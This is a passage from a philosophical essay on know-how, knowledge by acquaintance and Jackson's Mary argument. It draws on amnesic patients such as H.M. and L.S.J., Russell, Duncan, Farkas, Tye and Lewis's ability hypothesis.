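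Milner wanted to know whether H.M. could learn anything by repetition. In work published in 1962, she had him trace the outline of a star while he could see the star, the pencil and his hand only in a mirror. He therefore had to move the pencil in the opposite direction from the one the mirror showed. According to a textbook from Atlantic OER, he did 30 trials over three days. His tracing improved markedly, yet on the last trial he did not know that he had done the task before.

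Milner's abstract describes H.M. as learning at a normal rate, but her original test had no comparison group. When later researchers compared him with healthy people, he was clearly worse on every motor task except simple finger tapping, according to McDougle, Wilterson and colleagues in *Revisiting the Role of the Medial Temporal Lobe in Motor Learning* (2022). Still, he retained what he learned. Macmillan's *Implicit memory without explicit memory* charts a later series of tests in which he did seven trials a session on three successive days, and again after a week, 15 days and nearly a year. He improved from session to session but never remembered the earlier ones.

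### The case against intellectualism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument that anti-intellectualists draw from such patients:

- The procedural system is distinct from the declarative system.
- The procedural system alone encodes knowledge of how to make skilled movements.
- The declarative system alone encodes propositional knowledge.
- So some know-how does not require propositional knowledge.

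H.M. is the main evidence for the first premise. He began each day with no memory of the star or the mirror, so he knew no more facts about the task than he had the day before, yet he traced better. *Gestures make memories, but what kind?* (2015) tested patients with the opposite problem, intact declarative memory and impaired procedural memory, on a puzzle that involves moving discs. When healthy people explained their solution, their gestures reflected how they had moved the discs, and watching someone else's gestures changed how they moved them. Neither effect appeared in the patients.

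The philosopher Michael Devitt relies on psychology for the other premises too. He thinks procedural knowledge consists of embodied rules that people cannot consciously access and that the mind probably does not represent. On that view, a skilled person has no proposition to know.

### Stanley and Krakauer's reply

Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer answer this argument in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013) by pointing out that H.M. received verbal instructions every time he did the task. He forgot them afterwards, but he had them while he was tracing. A Macmillan textbook page also mentions that someone had to explain the task to him at each session.

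Stanley and Krakauer find the same pattern in an experiment by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, who gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools whose function nobody could guess by looking. The patients got better at handling the tools over several days, but only if the researchers explained each tool and its use again every day. Stanley and Krakauer remark that a tennis match would not go well if a player had to be reminded what a racket is.

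According to Stanley and Krakauer, these patients improved in motor acuity, the precision and smoothness of a movement, which increase with repetition. They compare this to the sharpening of perception. People can get better at detecting the direction of moving dots, for example, after training on displays too faint for them to notice any motion. Nobody would call that learning a fact, and Stanley and Krakauer would not call it a skill either. They follow Aristotle in holding that a skilled person can make mistakes on purpose, as Ryle's clown does when he tumbles. An archer can decide whether to shoot, and she knows that she could start by fitting an arrow to the bow, but people cannot decide in that way how a line will look to them.

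Skill, then, combines knowledge with acuity. A player learns the right stroke from a coach or from experience, and makes it precise through practice. Knowledge still matters for experts, because they can always take up a new action and refine it, as high jumpers did with the Fosbury flop. Stanley and Krakauer also reject the premise that propositional knowledge is always declarative, because they see no reason why knowing a fact should require being able to state it.

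This reply succeeds against the claim that the procedural system accounts for skill by itself, but the knowledge it identifies is limited. Someone told to trace a star while watching a mirror knows what the task is. H.M. had as much of this information on the first day, when he traced badly, as on the third, so it cannot explain his improvement. Stanley and Krakauer agree, which is why they bring in acuity. Ellen Fridland and Neil Levy use this concession to argue that if know-how involves more than declarative knowledge, the argument from cognitive science still succeeds in a weaker form.

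Intellectualists can resist this in two ways. Yuri Cath suggests that procedural representations may be necessary for know-how without being part of it. Pavese includes them in her theory as a nonconceptual counterpart of her practical senses. Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, object to the whole framework. They think Stanley and Krakauer can make skill depend on knowledge only because Stanley and Krakauer have already treated the two as separate.

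Stanley can also distinguish know-how from skill. In the 2013 paper, knowing how to swim is knowing facts, while being skilled at swimming also takes acuity. That keeps his view consistent, but H.M.'s case is still awkward for it. If H.M. knew better how to trace the star on the third day, his know-how improved without any gain in his knowledge of facts. If he did not, know-how leaves out much of what people practise for.

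### Habits and slips

Anti-intellectualists also object on the basis of how skilled movement works once a person has learned it. Stephens and Felix (2020), in *A Cognitive Perspective on Knowledge How*, call intellectualism neuro-psychologically implausible, drawing on research into slips, the errors people make when a well-practised routine takes over. In Donald Norman's 1981 theory of slips, a skilled person has to specify an action only at the highest level, such as driving to work. Lower-level schemas, which are stored patterns for familiar actions, then complete it largely by themselves, except at critical choice points.

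Someone whose office has moved can set out for the new one and arrive at the old one, even though she knows the new address. Similarly, after long training, rats go on pressing a lever for food even when experimenters have made the food worthless to them, whereas rats with less training cut back. Neuroscientists call the overtrained behaviour a habit, a response that a stimulus sets off regardless of the outcome.

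Intellectualists can use Ginet's example of the door to explain why habits are fast and unreflective. A more serious problem for them is that habits often don't change when the person learns something relevant, whereas we expect knowledge of a fact to change.

*Contributions of implicit and explicit memories to sensorimotor adaptation of movement extent* (2021) describes an experiment in which Pietro Mazzoni and Krakauer had people steer a cursor to targets on a screen, then rotated the cursor's path by 45 degrees. They told one group to compensate by aiming at the neighbouring target. This worked immediately, but the participants' errors grew as they continued, because an automatic process was also correcting for the rotation and pushed them past the target.

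Both sides can use this result. For anti-intellectualists, it shows that part of motor control is unaffected by propositional knowledge. Stanley and Krakauer can reply that such adaptation isn't a skill, because nobody does it intentionally. Norman's theory doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves room for knowledge at the top level and at the choice points, where Stanley and Krakauer want it. The driver who ends up at her old office went wrong at a choice point, so her trip is a poor model of skilled driving. Yet she drove competently all the way there, and schemas seem to have controlled most of her steering and braking.

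### Mirror drawing revisited

Recent experiments have changed our understanding of the task that made H.M. famous. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, Wilterson and Taylor (2021) had 12 healthy people practise reaching with mirror-reversed feedback for an hour a day over five days. Before each reach, participants tapped a screen to show where they intended to aim. The researchers subtracted this aim from the direction the hand moved and took the remainder as the automatic contribution. Participants had to move 45 degrees away from a target to hit it, and by the fifth day they were deliberately aiming 43.6 degrees away on average. The automatic process at first responded as if the display were rotated, which is the wrong correction for a mirror, and then faded almost to nothing.

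*Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* (Tsay, Kim and colleagues, 2024) attributes over 90 per cent of mirror-reversal learning to explicit strategy. So the classic demonstration of skill without knowledge uses a task that healthy people solve mostly by working out what to do. Krakauer, Taylor and McDougle all co-wrote this review, so the recent evidence for strategy comes largely from one group of collaborators.

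The finding supports Stanley and Krakauer but makes H.M. harder to explain. Wilterson and Taylor ask how he managed the task if the automatic process cannot solve it. Tsay and colleagues propose that he used strategies within each session and forgot them afterwards. That would explain his progress during a session, but he also retained an improvement from one day to the next, and he can't have done that by recalling a strategy. Motor acuity doesn't seem to explain it either, since a smooth and precise movement in the wrong direction does not trace a star. He may have retained something that is neither a reportable fact nor mere precision, which doesn't obviously fit a division of skill into knowledge and acuity.

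McDougle and colleagues looked for this remainder in another patient, L.S.J., who had lost nearly all of her hippocampus on both sides to encephalitis. In a pilot test with a plain cursor and circle, she kept forgetting what she was supposed to do. She had once been a keen amateur pilot, so the researchers turned the cursor into an aeroplane and the target into a runway, and she stopped forgetting. This is very direct evidence that a motor task requires a grasp of its goal.

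L.S.J. then learned to reach under mirror reversal over three days, cutting her error by about 23 degrees, compared with 27 for ten healthy people her age. When the researchers removed the mirror reversal, the healthy participants quickly returned to normal reaching, while she kept making the mirrored movements. She also adapted almost normally to a robot arm that pushed her hand sideways.

In a different task, participants pressed keys to move a helicopter across a grid to a landing pad. With a natural arrangement, where the left key moved it left, she did as well as anyone. With an arbitrary arrangement of three keys, she succeeded once in 33 attempts and gave up, and with six keys she never succeeded. Healthy participants learned both arbitrary arrangements. Players had to press the keys to discover what each one did, but what they learned was a fact, such as that a certain key moves the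 helicopter down and to the left. Her failure is therefore good evidence that acquiring some new skills depends on storing facts. However, the evidence comes from one person, whose injury extended beyond the medial temporal lobe on the left side, and the researchers could not measure her strategies directly.

Studies of other groups also find two processes that behave differently. *Early-Stage Alzheimer's Disease Affects Fast But Not Slow Adaptive Processes* (2024) found that patients adapted to a force on the arm slightly less well than healthy people. In a model of their learning, the difference came from a fast process that lost its gains too quickly from trial to trial, while a slow process was unaffected. The same kind of model also placed L.S.J.'s abnormality in the fast process, but hers lost its gains too slowly. The division extends beyond bodily movement. In *The Facilitation of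 Cognitive Procedures is not Dependent on Maintenance* (2026), people who had practised sorting examples into categories made later comparisons within those categories more efficiently, even when they could not recall the categories' names.

### What can such data decide?

These results strongly support the premise that the brain has separable systems. The conclusion about know-how also needs the other two premises, which match a category from neuroscience with a category from ordinary thought. Separate storage does not by itself mean a different kind of content. H.M.'s short-term memory was intact and his long-term memory was not, so those are separable too. But someone who remembers a telephone number for twenty seconds and someone who remembers it for life both know the same fact.

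Experiments can still rule out simple theories. L.S.J. failed to learn the arbitrary keys, so skill is not wholly procedural, and H.M. improved from day to day, so it does not consist entirely of facts that people can report. Experiments can also test whether a state behaves like knowledge, for example by checking whether it changes when the person receives new information. The strategies people report in mirror tasks change in this way, but the automatic corrections in Mazzoni and Krakauer's experiment did not. Najenson and Fresco (2021) argue in *The Role of Information in Knowledge-How* that intellectualists and their opponents both still need to explain what practice contributes to knowledge, and they propose a view that borrows from each.

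Suppose that H.M. had sat down at the mirror a year after his training, before anyone explained the task. An anti-intellectualist can say that he knew how to trace the star but had forgotten that he knew, since he would trace it well as soon as someone told him what to do. An intellectualist can say that he lacked the know-how until he heard the instructions, and that his earlier practice only made him better at using it. They can agree about every measurement of his brain and his errors and still disagree about whether he knew how, because they use "knowing how" for different parts of his competence.

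## Is acquaintance a kind of knowledge in its own right?

Know-how and acquaintance are the two candidates for knowledge whose content is not a proposition. Textbooks often count acquaintance as knowledge, but philosophers debating the nature of knowledge typically treat all of it as propositional. Duncan (2021), in *Suppose We Know Things*, finds this inconsistency striking. To defend the textbook view, someone would have to show that a person who tastes coffee thereby knows something, rather than just being in a good position to learn it, and that what she knows is the taste itself rather than some truth about it.

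### Two verbs for knowing

In 1865 the Cambridge philosopher John Grote distinguished knowing a thing or a person from knowing such and such about them. He pointed out that several languages have a separate verb for each. In German, *kennen* is the verb for knowing Berlin, and *wissen* is the verb for knowing that Berlin is a city. French has *connaître* and *savoir*. Grote called knowing the thing or person itself "knowledge of acquaintance", a phrase that William James popularised.

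Some languages, such as French, have separate verbs for knowing facts and knowing people, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that acquaintance is a kind of knowledge. Farkas (2019) observes in *Objectual knowledge* that two verbs might equally be a sign of two quite different relations, only one of which is knowledge. That reading doesn't easily explain why the French noun for knowledge in general, *connaissance*, comes from *connaître*, the verb for knowing people. English and Russian use a single verb for knowing people and knowing facts.

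The English phrase "knows the so-and-so" is also ambiguous. "Meno knows the way to Larissa" can mean that he has often walked the road, but it is also true if he has never left home and has only memorised the directions. In that case, he knows only that a certain road leads there. Even *kennen* and *connaître* can take a fact, a theory or a set of rules as their object, and knowing the rules of a game is presumably knowing some truths about what players may do. So a verb of knowing can take a noun even when the knowledge is propositional.

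### Russell on acquaintance and description

The classic theory of acquaintance comes from Russell's 1910–11 paper in *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays*. For Russell, awareness is direct only if it involves no inference. In a 1912 passage quoted in McGinn's *Knowledge of Things*, he called knowledge by acquaintance "logically independent of knowledge of truths", though he thought it rash to assume that people are ever acquainted with a thing without also knowing some truth about it.

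Russell held that people are acquainted with sense-data, the colours, shapes and sounds that the senses present, but not with physical objects. A woman looking at a table is acquainted with a brown patch, and knows the table only as the physical object that causes it. People are also acquainted with things they remember sensing and with what goes on in their own minds, such as their seeing the sun. Russell added universals, which are general qualities and relations. Someone who has seen enough yellow things becomes aware of yellow itself, and can judge that green is more like blue than yellow is. Russell was unsure whether people are acquainted with their own selves. He excluded other people's minds as well as their bodies, so nobody is acquainted with a friend in his sense of the word.

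We know everything else by description. To know something by description is to know that exactly one thing has a certain property, without being able to identify it with anything we are acquainted with. Russell's main example is Bismarck. Suppose that a woman who never met him says that he was an astute diplomat. If people are acquainted with themselves, Bismarck could have made a judgement about himself that had him as one of its parts. She can't do that. She has to think of him through some description, such as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire", and her thought in full is:

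Exactly one person was first Chancellor of the German Empire, and that person was an astute diplomat.

Bismarck is not a part of this thought. Most of its parts are universals, but Russell argued that "German" must lead back to some particular thing she has met, perhaps the look of Germany on a map or something she heard or read. Otherwise her description would be like "the longest-lived of men", which must fit somebody but gives her no other information about him. Another speaker may think of Bismarck under a different description. The two can still understand each other, because both know that there is a true proposition about Bismarck himself, although neither can grasp it directly.

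Even a name alone can be enough to think about someone. A schoolboy may think of Julius Caesar only as "the man whose name was Julius Caesar", where the name is a sound he has heard or a printed shape he has seen.

This analysis follows from Russell's principle of acquaintance, that any proposition we can understand must be "composed wholly of constituents with which we are acquainted". His reason was that nobody can judge or suppose something without knowing what the judgement is about. He took judging to be a relation between a mind and the things judged, so someone who judges that A loves B must be aware of A, love and B themselves. He rejected the view that she is aware only of her ideas of them, because the ideas would be a veil between her and the world.

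This reason does not fully support the principle. Understanding has to stop somewhere, since a person cannot explain every description by another, but it need not stop at things she is directly aware of unless judging is the relation Russell thought it was. The consequences are also severe. As Kriegel points out in *Knowledge‐by‐Acquaintance First*, Russell's view implies that someone acquainted with nothing could not know a single fact. The same would go for any machine that is aware of nothing. Kriegel wants to give the view a sympathetic hearing but adds that virtually nobody has defended it since Russell.

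### The case for knowledge of things

Philosophers disagree about whether Russell thought that acquaintance is itself knowledge or only the source of some knowledge of truths. Michael Tye argued in 2009 that it is itself knowledge. On his view, someone looking at a shade of red knows that shade just by being conscious of it, even if she knows no truths about it and no longer knows it a few moments after turning away. Earl Conee had made a similar proposal in 1994 about what a scientist who has only read about colours gains when she first sees red.

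Grzankowski and Tye, in *What Acquaintance Teaches*, offer an argument that such knowledge has no proposition as its content:

- A propositional state represents things as being some way, so we can ask when it would be accurate. If Anna believes that it is raining, her belief is accurate if it is raining.
- Some states are about a thing without representing it as being any way. John loves Bill, and it makes no sense to ask when things would be as John loves them to be.
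- Knowing the colour red, or the city of Austin, is like loving Bill in this respect.
- So knowing a thing is not a propositional state.

The comparison with love is open to doubt. It also makes no sense to ask when "the way to Larissa" would be accurate, yet the Meno who memorised the directions knows a truth. Grzankowski and Tye have a stronger case for simple qualities such as a smell. One whiff of a skunk is enough to know the smell. Reading about its chemistry afterwards would teach someone more about the smell, but she wouldn't know the smell itself any better.

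Duncan (2018), in *Knowledge of things*, argues first that awareness of things can be knowledge and then that such knowledge is not propositional. He imagines walking into a restaurant, seeing a friend at the back and making his way there past tables, chairs and a waiter. He moves his leg three inches to avoid a chair and later turns 28 degrees. He argues that he made these precise movements because he knew about the furniture. A critic could say that he only needed to be aware of it, much as someone will cross the street to buy a lemonade without knowing that the truck has driven off. Duncan replies that this wouldn't explain why he succeeded, since in distorting glasses he would also have had a visual experience of the room but would have bumped into the chairs. His awareness also does other things that philosophers expect of knowledge. It gives him evidence that his friend's shirt is green,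 and if he sees the waiter and walks into him anyway, he is to blame.

For the second step, Duncan looks at a shelf of 48 books. He sees them all without coming to believe that there are 48, or that the bright red one is 17 places from a tattered grey one. An opponent could say that he has many beliefs of the form "that book is there" and "its colour is that". Duncan answers that nobody forms so many thoughts while looking around. A person can also think "that table in the back" without having seen the table, so whatever makes such thoughts informative must come from seeing.

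He also argues that no sentence can fully convey the taste of a scallop, whereas a sentence can in principle express any proposition a person knows. This argument is less convincing because it assumes that all propositional knowledge can be put into words, but Stanley's boxer seems to know a truth that he can state only with the help of a demonstration. A diner with a scallop in her mouth can likewise say "It tastes like this."

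The two defences also conflict. Grzankowski and Tye treat being accurate or inaccurate as the mark of a propositional state. Duncan thinks that awareness can get things right or wrong, so by their test awareness as he describes it would be propositional. He offers a counterpart to Gettier's cases in which two wires are the same length, but the arrowheads on their ends make one look longer. Someone then tilts that wire away from the viewer, which makes it look shorter again, so the viewer sees the wires as equal by luck. But seeing the wires as equal is very close to representing the truth that they are equal.

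Duncan can reply that by "proposition" he means only the sort of thing that declarative sentences express, and that a picture can be accurate without being a sentence. If his opponents then widen the notion to include what pictures represent, he thinks they have changed the subject. So part of the dispute is about what counts as a proposition.

Atiq (2021), in *Acquaintance, knowledge, and value*, argues from the value of knowledge instead. He starts from David Chalmers's imagined Garden of Eden, where people perceive things with no chain of light and nerve signals in between, and apples are red in just the way they look. These people can seem better placed to know their world than we are to know ours. Atiq doubts that this is because our senses deceive us and theirs do not, since nothing in the look of an apple rules out a microscopic structure, and the people in Eden might be misled into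 looking for hidden causes that don't exist. He thinks Eden appeals to us because its inhabitants could know everything in it by acquaintance, which suggests that acquaintance has the value we find in knowledge. Someone who finds Eden attractive only because truths would be easier to discover there has no reason to agree.

### A source of knowledge, or knowledge itself?

A simpler view is that acquaintance leads to knowledge but is not itself knowledge. John DePoe holds that acquaintance is never enough for knowledge, and many philosophers who use acquaintance to explain how we know our own minds agree that a person must also form a belief. They still use acquaintance to explain how a chain of inferences can end, as Fumerton (1998) describes in *Knowledge by acquaintance and description*. If we could know a truth only by inferring it from another known truth, the inferences would never end.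 But a man in pain can know that he is in pain without inferring it, because he is aware of the pain itself, which makes his belief true.

Defenders of acquaintance as a distinct kind of knowledge often point out that nobody seems to know what an experience is like without having had it. Farkas replies that this doesn't favour their view, because knowing what coffee tastes like may be knowing a truth that a person can know only through acquaintance with the taste, which requires drinking coffee. The two theories disagree about whether what she knows is a proposition, but they agree that she could not have learned it from a book.

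Duncan's best argument against treating awareness as a mere source of knowledge is about evidence. A footprint is evidence of a burglar but is not itself knowledge, and it doesn't help a detective who is unaware of it. To have the evidence, the detective must be in some state of mind, and if awareness is enough, it is hard to see why awareness shouldn't count as knowing.

### Sellars and the Myth of the Given

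Wilfrid Sellars would say that awareness alone is not enough to justify a belief. In 1956 he attacked what he called the Myth of the Given, the idea that experience can support our beliefs before we bring any thought to it. Suppose that seeing a tomato justifies the belief that it is red. The seeing must then count in favour of the belief, roughly as a premise counts in favour of a conclusion. If seeing the tomato already involves taking something to be red, it has a proposition as its content, and the person needs the concept of red to have it. If it does not, it is only something that happens to her, and it supports the belief that the tomato is red no more than the belief that it is green. On this argument, no state without propositional content can justify a belief.

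John McDowell developed this objection and later softened it. By 2008 he no longer thought that experiences have propositional content, but he still held that having them draws on a person's concepts.

Duncan replies with examples of reasoning that does not seem to start from propositions. Someone who sees a blue patch, a blue-green patch and a red one has reason to believe that the blue-green patch is more like the blue one than like the red one. In a 1971 experiment, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people to judge whether two drawings showed the same solid figure. When the drawings did, the time people took increased linearly with the angle between the two views, as if they were turning one figure in their minds. Sun-Joo Shin has shown that Venn diagrams have formal rules of inference, as sentences do. These examples show that reasons need not take the form of sentences. They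 are less effective against Sellars, because a Venn diagram is true or false and so has the kind of content that he thought a reason must have.

Atiq concedes more to Sellars. He allows that acquaintance may count as knowledge only in someone who can also think about what she is aware of. He compares this to the way a painting's beauty might be worth nothing if there were no one to look at it, though we still value the painting and not the fact that it has viewers. He also uses Lewis Carroll's regress, on which Ryle relied, to argue that not everything that justifies a belief is a proposition, since a rule of inference helps to justify a conclusion without being one of the premises. This is a good answer to the claim that acquaintance could not justify anything. But his concession to Sellars implies that a creature incapable of propositional thought might be aware of colours without knowing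 them.

### Knowing a city and knowing a person

Tye and Conee both introduce acquaintance with everyday examples. Tye says he knows the city of Athens, a fellow philosopher and the thrill of driving fast. Farkas argues that these examples involve different relations. She can see a woman at the next table in a café without knowing her, and she has seen several cities from a train without knowing them. Grzankowski and Tye accept that such cases differ. One glance is enough to know a simple colour, but knowing a city takes time and comes in degrees. Someone who sat in Trafalgar Square for a month would still not know London.

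Acquaintance may also consist of more familiar kinds of knowledge. Farkas suggests that to know Budapest, a person must have spent time there and must probably be able to get around. That person will then know many truths about the city and have some abilities, and it is not clear that this account leaves anything out. Her knowledge of these truths has to come from her visits, but it is still knowledge of truths, just as the witness who saw Mark murder Tina knows a truth from having seen it happen.

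Grzankowski and Tye mention another possibility, that knowing London is being acquainted with enough of its parts, including its sounds and smells. Miller (2022), in *Epistemic Actions, Abilities and Knowing-How*, denies that acquaintance reduces to propositional knowledge, know-how or any combination of them. If a woman studied maps and films of Budapest until she could direct a taxi anywhere in the city, most people would probably say that she didn't know Budapest yet. This example doesn't settle the dispute, because Farkas can say that the woman's knowledge came from the wrong source, and Farkas's opponents can say that the woman hasn't encountered the streets themselves.

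People are harder to fit into Farkas's account. Farkas knows who Maryam Mirzakhani was (the first woman to win the Fields Medal in mathematics), but did not know her. Matthew Benton argued in 2017 that two people know each other only if they have been in contact and each has treated the other as a "you". On this view, knowing a person must be mutual, unlike knowing a city. Farkas thinks that treating someone as a "you" is partly a social and emotional attitude, like the care that friends have for each other. If so, knowing a person may well involve more than knowing truths about them, but the extra element is not knowledge. Grzankowski and Tye object that Farkas is judging knowledge of things by the standards of propositional knowledge.

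Farkas suggests that defenders of acquaintance should stop relying on examples like knowing a friend or a city. They could claim only that direct awareness of a colour or a pain is, like knowing a fact, a cognitive achievement that doesn't happen by accident. Atiq is wary of the word "achievement", since seeing a colour takes no effort and earns the viewer no credit. But he doesn't think this makes the awareness less valuable, because pleasure and friendship are no worse when they come easily.

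## What does Mary learn when she first sees red?

Most people first see red as babies, before they know any facts about it, so it is hard to tell what seeing adds to the facts. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined someone who learns the facts first. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, studying the world through a black-and-white television. She specialises in colour vision and has learned everything physical there is to know about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something when she left the room.

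The idea is older than Mary. In 1925 C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who could see the exact structure of an ammonia molecule but, Broad thought, still could not predict what ammonia smells like. The psychologist Knut Nordby was a partial real-life Mary, an expert on colour vision who saw no colours at all. Most people share Jackson's reaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* mentions a survey in which 82 per cent of respondents said that Mary, while still in the room, would not know what it is like to see red.

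### The argument against physicalism

Jackson used Mary to attack physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. The version that Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, called accurate runs as follows:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Her knowledge of other people is still incomplete at that point, since she learns something about them when she gets out.
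3. So there are truths about other people that physicalism leaves out.

"Physical" here covers everything in a completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, along with the causes and effects of every brain state. The premises are about other people because a physicalist can agree that Mary learns something about herself. Until she saw red, there were no facts about her own experience of red for her to know. But other people's experiences of tomatoes had a certain quality all along, and she was unaware of it. Jackson also denied that she could have worked this out earlier with a little more logic.

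In 1986 Jackson admitted that he could not prove his premises, and he gave up the conclusion in the late 1990s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*. He has been a physicalist since. The discussion continued because most physicalists also think Mary learns something and have to say what it is.

Martine Nida-Rümelin pointed out in the 1990s that Mary makes two advances at once. Her own character, Marianna, makes them one at a time. Marianna first sees colours when she moves from the black-and-white room to another room with chairs, tables and abstract paintings in arbitrary colours. When she looks at a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide, she may wonder which has the colour that other people see in a clear sky, and she may guess wrong. She finds out only when she goes outside.

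*Mary and Propositional Knowledge* objects that if Marianna knew all the physical facts, she would know which paint is on which chair and could match the colours to their names immediately. The paper instead imagines a Mary who has become afraid of colours and leaves the room in lenses that keep her sight black and white but display the name of the colour of whatever she looks at. For years she points at things and says, truthfully, "This is red." When she takes off the lenses, she already knows which things are red, so anything she learns then comes from seeing how red looks.

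### Could she have known already?

Daniel Dennett denies the second premise. He imagines that Mary's captors try to fool her by making a bright blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. Dennett thinks she would spot the trick. Because she knows everything physical, she would already know how blue and yellow things would each affect her nervous system, including what thoughts they would cause, so she could recognise her own reaction to blue. He suggests we find this hard to accept because we fail to imagine her knowing everything and imagine her knowing a great deal instead.

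Even if Dennett is right that Mary would not be fooled by a blue banana, she has to see it before she can notice her reaction, and recognising blue on sight is different from already knowing what it looks like. She might then form many new beliefs, such as that the sky causes *this* experience in other people, which suggests that her earlier knowledge was incomplete. Dennett needs the stronger claim that she could have worked out what blue looks like before leaving her room, and he later defended it with a robot version of Mary. His critics reply that physical knowledge should be available to any scientist, whatever her senses. A scientist blind from birth could learn the same physics, but it seems even less likely that she could work out from it what blue looks like.

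Daniel Stoljar objects more cautiously that none of us knows all the physical facts. One we are missing might let Mary work out how red looks, so our hunch that she couldn't is weak evidence. Tom McClelland adds that anyone who answers Stoljar must give a reason to think that even a finished science would leave out what red is like. They could then use that reason against physicalism directly, without the Mary case. This is a good criticism of the Mary argument as a proof, but it matters less for what people can learn from descriptions, because all the descriptions we have come from unfinished science.

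### A new fact

In 1982, Jackson answered that Mary learns a nonphysical fact about qualia, the felt qualities of experiences, such as the hurtfulness of a pain or the smell of a rose. He also thought that qualia have no effects on the physical world. If so, the look of red does nothing to make Mary gasp or say that she has learned something. It is also hard to see how she could remember the look the next day if it left no trace in her brain, since H.M. lost the ability to form such memories when he lost brain tissue. Jackson allowed that qualia might affect other mental states, but this could explain her memory of red only if that memory did not depend on her brain.

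Paul Churchland objected that the argument also seems to refute dualism, the view that the mind involves something non-physical. If a dualist lectured to Mary over her television about qualia and the laws of "ectoplasm", she would still learn something when she left the room. Jackson replied that such lectures could not tell her everything about qualia, whereas black-and-white lectures could in principle teach her all of physics.

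This reply assumes that if physicalism is true, lectures can teach everything there is to know. Torin Alter pointed out in 1998 that nobody had established this. Owen Flanagan similarly distinguishes the claim that everything is physical from the claim that the language of the physical sciences can express everything, and he thinks Mary's case may refute only the second. On this view, Mary gains propositional knowledge of a physical fact that she could not have learned from words.

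It is hard to say what makes a fact physical if physics cannot express it. One proposal is that a fact is physical in a broad sense if the facts that physics describes fully determine it. But Mary knows all those facts and can carry out any deduction, however long, so anyone who accepts the proposal must also accept that those facts can determine others that nobody could deduce from them.

### New abilities

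Laurence Nemirow suggested in 1980 that knowing what an experience is like means being able to recreate it in imagination. David Lewis's *What Experience Teaches* (1988) developed this into the ability hypothesis, on which the knowledge consists of abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience. After seeing a tomato, Mary can remember its colour, imagine her grey door painted red, and recognise other red things without an instrument. In 1983 Lewis also mentioned the ability to predict one's own behaviour. For example, someone who has tasted Vegemite can tell whether he would want more. Nobody expects a lecture to give people such abilities, so it is no surprise that Mary's lectures did not.

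Lewis argued that the only alternative to the ability hypothesis was that Mary gains what he called phenomenal information. Seeing red would then rule out some possibility that all her physical knowledge had left open. Two possible worlds could therefore be physically identical but differ in what red is like, and physicalism would be false. The ability hypothesis explains the same observations without making physicalism false. Lewis's argument will persuade mainly people who already find physicalism more plausible than phenomenal information.

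Jackson replied with a story in which Mary once heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds. When she sees her first tomato, she thinks she now knows more about other people's experiences. Then she remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalising from a single case. Her abilities stay the same while she worries, so she cannot be worrying about them. Schwarz points out in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not* that Lewis can accept part of this. Lewis agreed that only someone who has seen red can wonder whether other people have *this* kind of experience, but he denied that being able to wonder about it is the same as knowing what red is like.

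Counterexamples are a stronger objection to Lewis's view. A shopper comparing two paint samples can see that the reds differ slightly, and while she looks at one of them she knows exactly what it is like. An hour later she cannot picture that red as distinct from the other or pick it out from a chart. She knew what the shade was like without having the lasting abilities that Lewis listed. Earl Conee describes a person who cannot imagine colours at all but who seems to know what green is like while staring at something green.

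One could say that the ability that matters is being able to think "*this* shade" about an experience while having it. Michael Tye considered this revision in 2000 and rejected it, because Mary could be so distracted when she first sees red that she pays her experience no attention. She would have the ability without using it, and would not yet know what red is like. Tye concluded that a person knows what an experience is like if she is attending to it and knows that it is like *this*, or if she has Lewis's abilities. This two-part account is untidy, but it explains both the case of the shopper looking at the sample and why people still know what red is like when they are asleep.

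The abilities may not be sufficient either. Conee's Martha is very good at visualising shades that fall between ones she has seen. She has seen burgundy and fire red, and someone tells her that cherry red is midway between them. She can now imagine cherry red, but until she does, she doesn't know what it is like. Raymont (1999), in *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument*, uses examples of this kind to defend Jackson against Lewis and Nemirow. He points out that a person seeing a colour for the first time does not yet remember it. Memory is therefore not necessary for knowing what the colour is like, so this knowledge cannot consist in a set of abilities that includes memory.

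Lewis's defenders could answer that Martha already knows what cherry red is like in the way that someone who can do a sum already knows the answer, but that is a loose use of "knows". A short description was enough to give Martha a new ability because she had already seen similar colours. Descriptions can therefore extend a person's experience of colour, even if they can't give that experience to someone who has none.

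### If know-how is knowledge of facts

Lewis said that knowing what an experience is like "isn't knowing-that. It's knowing-how." This contrast fails if intellectualism is true, that is, if know-how is knowledge of facts. In their 2001 paper, Stanley and Williamson argued that for Mary to know how to imagine red is for her to know, of some way, that it is a way for her to imagine red, and to grasp this under a practical mode of presentation. On that view she learns a fact after all, or at least knows one that Lewis did not mention. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* argues that Lewis's strategy would fail even if intellectualism were false. Equating what Mary gains with abilities doesn't settle whether gaining them involves learning facts, so we still have to examine Mary's situation, just as we would without the hypothesis.

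Stoljar, in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, presents the problem as a dilemma. While in her room, Mary either knew the proposition about how to imagine red or did not.

- If she knew *p*, she already knew how to imagine red. Lewis then can't say that she gained know-how when she came out, and has lost his explanation of why she seems to learn something.
- If she did not know *p*, she learned a truth when she came out, and it looks as though her earlier knowledge of the facts was incomplete.

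Yuri Cath answers that Mary knew *p* in her room under a theoretical mode of presentation and now knows it under a practical one. She enters a new state of knowledge but learns no new proposition, much as Hannah does when she learns to ride a bicycle in a way she had already seen a cyclist use. This answer works for some versions of the ability hypothesis, but Cath and Stoljar doubt that it suits Lewis's. Lewis thought that new ways of representing old facts could not explain Mary's progress. Someone who learns Russian also gains new ways of representing things, and nobody concludes that there are facts only Russian speakers can know.

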